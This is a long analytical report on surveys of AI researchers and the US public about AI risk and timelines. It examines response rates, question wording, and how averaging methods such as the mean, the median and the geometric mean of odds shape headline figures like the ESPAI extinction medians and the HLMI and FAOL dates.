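Surveys can instead include only people who study the dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, required participants to have either at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job in AI governance or at an AI research lab, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about. This removes the complaint that respondents have never considered the question, but people often choose to work on a danger because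 they already think it is serious. The definition of an expert can therefore affect the result even before invitations are sent.

The way the researchers recruited these experts may have strengthened the effect. They invited people from a database and asked participants to nominate colleagues (snowball sampling). Of the 826 people they approached this way, 163 (20%) took part. The other 109 came through professional networks or a public form where people could nominate themselves, and nobody can calculate a response rate for them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that people who nominate themselves for a survey about AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. The 20% response rate is higher than those of recent ESPAI rounds, but that doesn't make this group more representative of AI researchers.

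Staff at the companies building the most advanced systems are hard to reach under most of these definitions, because they publish less than academics. About 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. It is unclear which way the results would move if more company staff took part. In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI risks. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, but there were only about eighteen of them. In 2023, AI Impacts found a median estimate of extinction risk of at least 5% among both industry and academic researchers.

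Most of these people come from firms in general, and those at the leading AI companies may differ. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. So more than a handful of people there are concerned about the speed of progress. But the signatories chose to sign, and it is unknown how many others saw the statement and declined, so the signatures don't show what percentage of employees share that concern.

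### Comparing the surveys

The UCL survey was larger than any round of ESPAI but had a lower response rate. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4% and O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but the two figures count different things. The UCL team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The team analysed the 4,260 (4.3%) who finished and ticked "yes" on the consent form. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 14% of the people invited reached the last question, so the fairest comparison is between 14% and 5.3%.

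The UCL team offered no payment, so it probably relied more than AI Impacts did on people's interest in the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative of AI researchers. Non-response is therefore as much a reason for caution about their 3% as about ESPAI's 10% median.

Pew analysed answers from 1,013 AI experts, collected between August and October 2024. It did not weight them, because there are no reliable figures for the whole population of AI experts, and it says the results represent only the experts who responded. The lack of such figures is a more basic problem than a low response rate. Pew reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for its panel of US adults, counting people who declined to join and those who later left, but it can weight that panel to match the US population.

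The main surveys of experts compare as follows. The Cybernews figures come from Playtech, and Pew's from eWeek.

| Survey | Who could take part | People analysed | A result about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2024 | Authors at six leading venues | 1,580 | 51% put extinction or similar at 10% or more |
| UCL, 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | 3% named existential risk as their main worry; 9% said risks outweigh benefits |
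| Pew, 2024 | Conference authors and presenters living in the US | 1,013 | 15% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
| Field, 2025 | People with a year's machine-learning experience or a published paper | 111 | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% said such risks are overstated |
| Delphi study, 2025 | Specialists in AI harms | 272 | 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years |
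| Cybernews, 2026 | Authors of AI papers and preprints | 103 | 55% wanted to slow or pause the most advanced AI |

Most of the results in this table don't contradict each other, because the questions are different, though a journalist could use them to argue either that experts are alarmed or that they are relaxed. The Delphi study, for example, counts more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction. Even within Field's survey, the percentages imply that at least about a fifth of respondents agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are generally overstated.

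The surveys of researchers are more consistent on whether AI will do more good than harm. In the UCL survey, 87% said the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. In Pew's, 47% of experts were more excited than concerned, about three times the share who were more concerned than excited. Optimists also outnumbered pessimists in ESPAI and the Cybernews poll. Non-response probably didn't produce this pattern in all four surveys, since they used different lists, invitations and payments. But it could have, because researchers who never answer surveys are missing from all of them.

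None of these comparisons shows how much non-response affects the extinction estimates. To measure that, two research groups would have to ask the same population the same question but recruit people differently, for example with and without payment. If the answers were similar at response rates of 5% and 15%, non-response would be less of a concern, though both surveys might still miss the same kind of person.

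The Cybernews poll of October 2026 has the most recent data but is the weakest evidence in the table. According to Playtech, 44% of the 103 participants came from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America, and they worked in fields ranging from AI alignment to autonomous systems. Playtech does not report how Cybernews chose the researchers or how many it invited, so one can't calculate the worst-case range. Playtech also warns that the results are not a consensus of the field.

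Some of the coverage was less careful. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report, said that more than half of researchers wanted to slow down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, took the poll as a sign that unease about the pace of AI was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". But ESPAI, with far larger samples, had already shown widespread unease, and a poll that Cybernews has run only once can't show that opinion has changed. The majority is also fragile, since it would have disappeared if five of the people in it had answered differently. The 55% combines 39.2% who wanted to slow development and 15.7% who wanted a temporary halt, together 56 of the 102 respondents.

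## How much do the wording and the averaging decide the result?

The forecast date for human-level AI depends heavily on the question, so AI Impacts would not have found a single date even if every researcher it invited had answered. In 2023, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 when AI Impacts asked about all tasks (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), but not until 2116, 69 years later, when it asked about all occupations (full automation of labour, or FAOL). In the 2024 round, the gap was 56 years, according to Portfolio.

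The order of the two dates is as odd as the size of the gap, since FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. It could arrive earlier, because many tasks are not part of any job.

AI Impacts assigned people to the two questions at random (1,714 answered the first and 774 the second), so the gap isn't due to different kinds of people answering them. The raw answers also differ widely, so the calculations didn't create the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows this in a reanalysis of the 2023 data. When respondents were asked how likely the milestone was within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

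The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates was about 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022, and has narrowed since. But both dates have also moved closer to the present, and FAOL has gone from being about 2.7 times as many years away as HLMI in 2016 to about four times as many in 2023 and 2024.

### Possible explanations for the gap

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who fears a world war can therefore give FAOL a lower probability for that reason, but not HLMI. This may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. When Adamczewski reran the published calculation, the chance of HLMI reached 80% in 2110. To bring that down to 50%, researchers would have to put the chance that some disaster stops AI progress for the rest of the period at nearly 40%, since 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5.

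The questions that come before FAOL may matter more. Respondents first estimate when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they name an existing occupation that they think will be among the last to become automatable, and estimate a date for that too. Someone who has just given 2120 for one job can't consistently answer that all jobs will be automatable by 2047. People who get the HLMI question aren't first asked to think of such a job. If this is the main reason for the gap, the later date may be the more considered one, though focusing on one unusually difficult job could also make people's estimates too late.

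Respondents may also understand "occupation" differently from "task". Both definitions are about feasibility, but a question about jobs can easily make people think of trade unions, licensing laws and customers who prefer a human. Even a specialist review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question explicitly tells respondents to ignore deployment.

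The cause of the gap is still unknown. Grace and colleagues write that if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, meaning a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its content. To find the cause, AI Impacts could vary one feature at a time. For example, it could ask a random half of respondents about truck drivers and surgeons before the HLMI question, and see whether their HLMI date moves towards 2100.

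The 2023 survey contains a third, indirect forecast. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human level since they started working in it. If an area has covered 40% of the distance in ten years, the remaining 60% will take another fifteen at the same speed. Projecting the responses forward in this way gives a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because reaching human level in one area, such as speech recognition, is much easier than reaching it in everything.

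### Naming a year or naming a probability

The two formats of the timeline questions also produce different dates. Half the respondents name years for three probabilities (10, 50 and 90%), and the other half give probabilities for three dates, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead.

In 2023, the answers in the first format gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and those in the second gave the same chance within 34 years. AI Impacts combined the two to get its published date of 2047. The first format alone would have given a date of about 2040, and the second about 2057.

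In 2016 and 2022, too, respondents who were asked for probabilities by fixed dates gave later forecasts than those who were asked for years, and the same was true for other milestones. Adamczewski gives the example of retail salespeople. When respondents were asked how likely it was that machines could do this job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But when others were asked for the year with a 50% chance, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

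One possible reason is that people who see "10, 20 and 40 years" take the range as a hint and spread their probabilities across it, whereas people who see only probabilities have to come up with the years themselves. This is a guess, and even if it is right, it doesn't show which format better captures what researchers believe. Some may have no settled belief. Adamczewski notes that because the answers are so sensitive to framing, a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

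The 17-year difference between question formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. But the difference in format did not cause that shift, because both rounds used both formats. The later of the two 2023 dates was 34 years away, which is still closer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

### Turning three answers into a curve

AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers before averaging, because some respondents name three years and others give three probabilities, which can't be averaged directly. The curves also let it compare survey rounds, because "20 years from now" meant 2036 to respondents in 2016 and 2043 to those in 2023.

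The gamma distribution, the family of curves that AI Impacts uses, has two adjustable parameters. A gamma curve can therefore pass exactly through two points, but usually not through three. AI Impacts chooses the curve that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²,

where the p's are the respondent's three probabilities and the q's are the curve's probabilities for the same years.

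Adamczewski objects that this formula treats a difference of 10 percentage points the same way everywhere. Moving from 45% to 55% is a mild change of opinion, but moving from 90% to nearly 100% removes almost all doubt. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%, which reduced the chance of it taking longer from one in 10 to one in 5,000.

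A common alternative is the log loss,

−Σ [pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)],

which grows very quickly when a curve is almost certain of something the respondent doubted. Adamczewski also tried curves that pass through all three points. They come from his own proprietary software, but he published the fitted curves so that others can check the results.

He estimates that the original method fits more than 15% of respondents extremely badly. But when he combined everyone's curves, neither the new formula nor the new curves made much difference, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. The choice of curve therefore matters little for the group's forecast in ESPAI, but readers shouldn't trust any one person's fitted curve.

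### Combining the curves

AI Impacts combines the curves by taking the mean probability for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. Suppose five researchers put the chance of FAOL by 2060 at 0, 0, 2, 10 and 90%. The mean is 20.4% and the median is 2%. For 2200 the same five say 5, 60, 95, 100 and 100%, so the mean is 72% and the median is 95%. The median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it, which makes the group look more confident about when the event will happen.

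Adamczewski finds this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four individual occupations. His method and the original one give similar years for a 50% chance, so the choice between mean and median matters much less for that year than for the early and late dates.

One could also average the years instead of the probabilities, but a few enormous answers would then dominate the result. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for FAOL to reach a 90% chance, the median answer was 100, but the mean was about a million. The median, by contrast, gives the same curve whether one takes it across years or probabilities.

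The table below compares the published method with Adamczewski's preferred one, which also combines the answers about tasks and occupations. His rerun of the published method gives 2110 for FAOL instead of 2116.

| Calculation, 2023 data | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

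The absurd-looking year 2843 comes from averaging probabilities. If a quarter of the respondents think FAOL will never happen, the mean can't rise above 75%, however sure the others are. The median doesn't depend on how strongly the minority disagrees, so it reaches an 80% chance much sooner.

The median has a weakness too. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers who put the chance of FAOL near zero and another who put it near 100%. With such a split, the median can jump from one cluster to the other when a few people change their minds, while the mean falls in between, where few answers lie. He has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, which he calls a reasonable option.

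### What to report instead of a single year

The change Adamczewski is most confident about is showing how widely respondents differ, which alters none of the calculations. The graphs in earlier ESPAI papers surround the group's curve with a 95% confidence interval. This band shows how precisely the survey measures the average, so it shrinks as the sample grows, even if respondents disagree as much as before. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of the curves. For the chance that all tasks or occupations are automated by 2048, this band runs from 1% to 60%.

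He also recommends giving two dates with their probabilities instead of the year when the probability reaches 50%. His short version is that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. A government could use this more easily than "2073" because it shows that full automation might become feasible fairly soon or might take the rest of the century. A longer version that includes the range of opinion is harder to follow, and at least one reader found it incomprehensible.

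His proposal to merge HLMI and FAOL is more debatable, and he has only moderate confidence in it. He argues that people will remember one number whatever the survey's organisers do, and that separate results let writers choose the one they prefer. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of these gave only HLMI, the earlier date, and the seventh gave both.

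Seven articles are a very small sample, but the pattern fits the way newspapers cover the survey. The 2073 date combines the answers to two questions and depends on weighting them equally, for which there is no special reason. If one question is badly designed, combining the answers reduces the error without removing it. Publishing both dates in the same sentence would take more words, but it would warn readers that the answer depends on the question.

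AI Impacts announced the reanalysis in December 2024, and Adamczewski says it plans to use his code for later rounds. For the old calculations, someone had to run a set of files by hand in an order nobody had written down, so the new code at least makes the results easier to check. Portfolio's report on the 2024 round still gives HLMI and FAOL separately.

### One figure for the risk of extinction

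The extinction questions need no curves, because each respondent gives a single probability, but the choice of average matters even more. Suppose five researchers put the risk at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 17.2%, so two newspapers could correctly report the same answers as a one-in-twenty or a roughly one-in-six chance of extinction.

A third summary is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. To combine N answers, one multiplies their odds o₁ to o_N, takes the Nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

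O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × o_N)^(1/N), and p = O / (1 + O).

The five researchers' odds are about 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. The fifth root of their product is 0.0457, or a probability of about 4.4%.

The three summaries respond very differently when one of the researchers changes an answer:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5, 20, 60% | 5% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
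| The lowest falls from 0.1 to 0.0001% | 5% | 17.2% | 1.1% |
| The middle one rises from 5 to 10% | 10% | 18.2% | 5.0% |
| The highest rises from 60 to 99% | 5% | 25.0% | 9.6% |

The median best describes what a typical respondent thinks, and a few joke answers or typos hardly affect it. But it can double when respondents in the middle change their answers slightly, as in the third row, which resembles the change between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

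The mean is useful to someone who must act and can't tell which expert is right. If an official gives each of the five researchers an equal chance of having the correct probability, the official's own probability should be 17.2%. But 12 of those 17.2 points come from the person who said 60%, so if that person is careless or likes to shock, the mean is badly wrong.

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to differences between very small answers. An answer of 0.0001% lowers it much more than an answer of 0.1%, which is a thousand times larger, but the two have almost the same effect on the ordinary mean. Adamczewski thinks this makes the geometric mean attractive in theory, but only if one believes the extreme answers. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the result zero, even if everyone else gives a high probability, and a single answer of 100% likewise makes it 100%. He couldn't apply it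 to the ESPAI timelines because many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

Analysts can avoid the problem by replacing extreme answers with milder ones, such as by raising answers below 1% to 1%, but the cut-off then largely determines the result. Adamczewski found that, for the timeline questions, the ordinary mean gives roughly the same result as a geometric mean of odds with answers below 10% raised to 10% and answers above 90% lowered to 90%. How confident the most confident people are therefore has little effect on the ordinary mean.

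### Percentages or "1 in X"

People who rarely deal with small probabilities may type 5% when they mean "extremely unlikely". Karger and colleagues (2023) found evidence that the answer format can greatly change estimates. They gave respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The estimates were lower than with the usual format by a factor of almost a million. That reduction would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

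It matters who these respondents were, because AI researchers probably work with probabilities more often than most people do. AI Impacts describes them only as "a group of respondents". In her reply to the finding, Grace leaves open whether the effect would also occur among people with a highly quantitative education, which suggests that the respondents were not specialists.

Grace doubts that the finding undermines ESPAI. She argues that a researcher who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would choose 0 or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they were all confused and trying to write tiny numbers. She accepts that many of the 0 and 1% answers may stand for probabilities far below 1%. That would not change the median and would barely change the mean, but it could greatly lower a geometric mean of odds, as in the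 second row of the table above.

Grace's first argument assumes that respondents start with a definite number and then round it. If they start with only a vague feeling that extinction is unlikely, the format may influence the number they give, and 5% is a natural way to write "unlikely" as a percentage. She also argues that if careful thought led to tiny numbers, respondents who had thought most about the subject would give lower estimates than the others, which they don't. This is reasonable evidence, although people who take the risk seriously are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

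Even if the effect is real, the lower estimates may not be more accurate. The experiment both changed the format and supplied examples, and an example such as lightning might pull answers down whatever the true risk is. A fairer test would give some respondents only the new format, and others the new format with examples of more likely events, such as the one-in-six chance of rolling a six.

Grace wrote in October 2025 that, as far as she knew, only one study had observed the effect. Giving a few hundred randomly chosen researchers in ESPAI the "1 in X" version would be a cheap way to repeat the experiment. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether the 5% and 10% medians depend on the percentage format.

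### What counts as "extinction or similar"?

Two researchers can give the same answer to the ESPAI question and expect very different futures, because the question combines human extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who puts the chance of literal extinction at 9% and the chance of disempowerment at 1% would answer 10%, and so would one who puts extinction at 0.1% and disempowerment at 9.9%.

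"Disempowerment" is also open to interpretation. Suppose machines run the economy and the government, and people live comfortably but can never take back control. Some respondents would call this a catastrophe as bad as extinction, while others might find it pleasant, so their answers could differ even if they made the same forecast. Grace adds that the two halves of the phrase may suggest different causes. A headline about "extinction" might make readers think of an engineered virus, when the respondents had a gradual loss of political control in mind.

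AI Impacts could ask respondents to divide their probability between extinction and disempowerment, and could give them one or two short descriptions of futures that count as disempowerment. This would make the results somewhat harder to compare with earlier rounds, unless only part of the sample got the new version.

The wording affects the results. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on which question they answered. When the organisers of the Harvard event reused the general question, they added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists this among the possible reasons for the audience's much higher estimates, and some people may have taken the word to mean a future without safeguards.

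The word "could" may also affect the results. ESPAI presents an argument that once AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But when ESPAI asked for the probability of dramatically faster technological progress two years after HLMI, the median was only 20%. The two answers are compatible, since the periods differ and people can agree that something could happen without expecting it. Quoting only the first would make researchers sound much surer of dramatically faster progress than they are.

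Percentages from different surveys are even easier to confuse. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, an Indian news report, cites AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. It then reports 10% from the Delphi study of AI risks, but for a catastrophe within five years without further safeguards. The 2024 ESPAI median is also 10%, for extinction or disempowerment at any time in the future. The Delphi study would count a financial disaster costing $150 billion as a catastrophe, but Hinton's and ESPAI's figures don't cover such an event.

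### Predicting a vote

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of a result from LEAP, its repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The survey described three scenarios for AI by 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

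But panellists had predicted what percentage of the LEAP panel would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the best match for what had happened, rather than the chance of the scenario itself. The question takes this form so that the institute can later check the answers by polling the panel. Forecasts that use a vague phrase such as "rapid progress" are otherwise hard to check.

A reader raised two objections. First, a scenario can be the closest of three without coming true, so the institute should at least have written that the figures referred to the best match. Second, a predicted vote share is not a probability, since a candidate who expects 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

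The relation between the two can be written out. Let P be a panellist's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose the rapid scenario if progress really were rapid, and b the share that would choose it otherwise. The expected share is then

aP + b(1 − P).

This equals P if everyone on the panel will recognise what has happened, so that a = 1 and b = 0. But a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, has P = 0 and b = 0.23, and so answers 23%. The average of 23% is therefore compatible with a wide range of beliefs about AI.

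The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The answers did not change, and they don't contain enough information to work out the probabilities that the institute first claimed to report. To get those, it would have to ask another question, such as how likely it is that more than half the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

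## What can polls of the public tell us about concern over AI?

In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, 73% of US adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When Gallup asked people that month to name the country's most important problem in their own words, only 1% mentioned computers or technology, according to its *Most Important Problem*. Both figures can be right, because a person may find a danger alarming when a pollster describes it but hardly think about it otherwise.

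Pollsters were asking the public about AI well before chatbots became popular, and the AI SHARE database includes studies from as early as 2014. When GovAI surveyed 2,000 US adults in June 2018, 41% supported the development of AI and 22% opposed it, but 82% agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree, so the 82% figure is weak evidence about which rules they would accept.

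### Rethink Priorities' polls of 2023

In the spring of 2023, a group of technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in some kinds of AI research. In April, Rethink Priorities polled US adults about the idea. It recruited 2,523 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and kept the 2,444 who consented, answered the questions and passed attention checks.

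Prolific's members are volunteers, so Rethink Priorities adjusted the results with multilevel regression and poststratification, a more elaborate form of weighting. A statistical model estimates how opinion varies with traits such as age, income, education, party and state. For each combination j of these traits, it predicts the share θⱼ of people who hold a view. The pollster then averages the predictions, counting each in proportion to the number Nⱼ of US adults with that combination:

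θ = (N₁θ₁ + N₂θ₂ + …) / (N₁ + N₂ + …).

The sample may contain only one low-income woman over 65 from Vermont, or none. The model can still make a prediction for such women because it draws on the answers of other women, older people and Vermonters. Like simpler weighting, it can't correct for Prolific members being keener on technology than other people with the same traits, or for the absence of people who are never online. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate that about 7% of US adults never used the internet in 2021. If 59% of everyone else held a view and none of those 7% did, the share among all adults would be 55%, so leaving out this group can't change the result much on its own.

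In the April poll, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. The polling company YouGov had recently asked the public about the same proposal in three wordings, and found 58 to 61% in favour and 19 to 23% against. One of YouGov's wordings mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had signed, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. Rethink Priorities suggests this more neutral wording may explain the lower support. But one of YouGov's wordings also included a short statement of the opposing view, and 60% still supported a pause, so there may be another reason.

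Polls differed more on regulation. Rethink Priorities found that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, with 21% against. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question three months earlier and found 55% in favour and 41% against. Both polls found majority support for regulation, but only Monmouth's suggests that it would be strongly contested.

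The April poll also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Only 9% thought this at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Some people may hide such a fear to avoid looking unhinged, so Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to guess how many other Americans held it. The average guess for the ten-year version was 18%, twice the share who reported the fear themselves. The poll can't show whether the higher guesses reflect fears that people didn't want to admit or an overestimate of how worried others are.

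In early June 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 US adults about a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59% of US adults agreed and 26% disagreed.

This time respondents gave the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The mean was 26% and the median 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero. The public's median was higher than the researchers' median of 5% that year. Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may not understand what different probabilities imply, and that asking for percentages probably affects their answers.

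### Why people disagreed with the statement

Rethink Priorities then put the CAIS statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their comments into themes, and one comment can belong to several:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
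| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was to the comparison with other dangers. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Such a person might still support strict rules for AI, so the 26% who disagreed in June may not all oppose action. Rethink Priorities points out that people who agreed do not necessarily support any particular policy.

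Many respondents thought that because AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to work on the problem now. They may have assumed there would be enough time to respond later, but few said so. Others wrote that a program can only do what people program it to do. A count of agreement and disagreement would not show these misunderstandings.

### Worry in daily life

In 2023 YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities objected that "concerned" is ambiguous, as it is in ESPAI, because it could also mean only that a respondent felt anxious. It therefore asked people how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on them and on society.

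Rethink Priorities asked about this worry in both 2023 polls and in Pulse, a larger survey that tracks attitudes to several causes. The first wave of Pulse ran from July to September 2024. The second ran from February to April 2025 and included about 5,600 adults.

| Worry about AI in daily life | April 2023 | June 2023 | Mid-2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
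| Only a little bit | 45% | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% | 27% | 29% |
| A lot, or nearly all the time | 7% | 8% | 14% | 15% |

A few of these figures come from subtraction, so they may be off by a point because of rounding. The share who worried at least a fair amount rose from 28% to 44% in two years, but most people still worried little or not at all.

Rethink Priorities summarises the change with a measure called the probability of superiority. Take one random person from each of two surveys, A and B. The measure is the chance that the person from A worries more, with ties counting as half:

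P(A > B) + ½ P(A = B).

A value of 50% means that neither group worries more. Comparing early 2025 with April 2023 gives 59%, but the comparison with mid-2024 gives only 51%, so worry may have been levelling off. Rethink Priorities wrongly explains the 59% as the share of adults who would report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023. The measure compares random pairs of people, so it doesn't show how many individuals changed.

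Rethink Priorities expected a third survey wave in late 2025 to show whether worry had stopped rising, but it seems not to have published one, so its newest figures on daily worry are about a year and a half old.

### How far AI ranks below other problems

In the April 2023 poll, people chose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last among the five specific causes, with 4%. People who consider AI dangerous could still have chosen another cause because they thought it more likely.

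Gallup's open question is even less likely to prompt people to name AI, because the interviewer doesn't mention it. In July, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,200 adults (Gallup, 2026). The margin of error was 4 percentage points, compared with 2.8 from the simple formula, because Gallup includes the extra variation from weighting. Fewer than 0.5% of respondents, or at most about six people, mentioned computers or technology. The share reached 1% in August and September, when 30% named the government or poor leadership.

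Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it may count someone who fears that AI will take people's jobs under unemployment. But only 1% named unemployment in September, so it can't have counted many people this way. The environment, including climate change, also got 1%, even though many Americans care about the climate. The 1% for technology similarly shows that something else comes to mind first for nearly everyone, not that the other 99% are calm about AI. Days before the midterm elections, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities.

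Far more people report concern about AI when the pollster lists it as an option. In Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears, conducted in April 2026, 51.9% of 1,221 adults said they were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, which ranked third among all fears. Harm to the economy from AI ranked seventh, at 49.7%. This was the first year in which Chapman asked specifically about fears of AI, so they could hardly have made the top ten before. The Greek news site Gazzetta.gr reported the result under the headline *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* ("Artificial intelligence entered the 10 greatest fears for the first time").

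Here are the main results for each way of asking:

| What people had to do | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Say how concerned they were about a described danger (Quinnipiac University) | September 2026 | 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
| Agree or disagree with a statement (Rethink Priorities) | June 2023 | 59% agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority |
| Say how afraid they were of items on a list (Chapman, from Gazzetta.gr) | April 2026 | 52% afraid that AI would harm politics |
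| Say how much they worried in daily life (Rethink Priorities) | Early 2025 | 44% at least a fair amount |
| Choose the likeliest cause of extinction (Rethink Priorities) | April 2023 | 4% chose AI |
| Name the country's most important problem (Gallup) | September 2026 | 1% named computers or technology |

The rows of the table differ in date and in the danger they cover, so the table is only a rough guide. But the gap between the first and last rows is too large for differences in month or sample to explain.

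These figures are useful for different decisions. A legislator who wants to know whether a safety law would anger voters can learn something from prompted questions, since she will be raising the subject herself. A party choosing what to campaign on would do better with Gallup's question. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions largely determine policy, whatever people tell pollsters they want.

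### What can distort an answer

Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster shows them. In a June 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, 59% of people said they agreed with the CAIS statement and 58% said they supported it. Comparing these results does not test for agreement bias, because a positive answer to either question favoured the statement. A proper test would show a random half of the sample the opposite statement, that AI extinction risk should not be a global priority. If 59% agreed with the original and 55% agreed with its opposite, neither figure would be good evidence of public opinion.

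The second wave of Pulse offers some indirect evidence of concern. People rated statements from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). The statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, and one that put ethical problems such as bias ahead of more speculative harms averaged 1.0. People who agreed with one tended to agree with the other, though activists often treat the two positions as rivals. Agreement bias probably doesn't explain this pattern, because it would also make people agree that AI development should speed up. That statement averaged −0.3, and people who agreed with the first two tended to disagree with it. So most respondents were probably expressing a real, if general, unease about AI.

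The same survey tested the effect of wording. A random half of those who rated the statements saw the ethics statement without its comparison to speculative harms. This version averaged 1.4, compared with 1.0 for the version that included the comparison. Some people apparently care about bias and privacy but don't want to dismiss the larger dangers.

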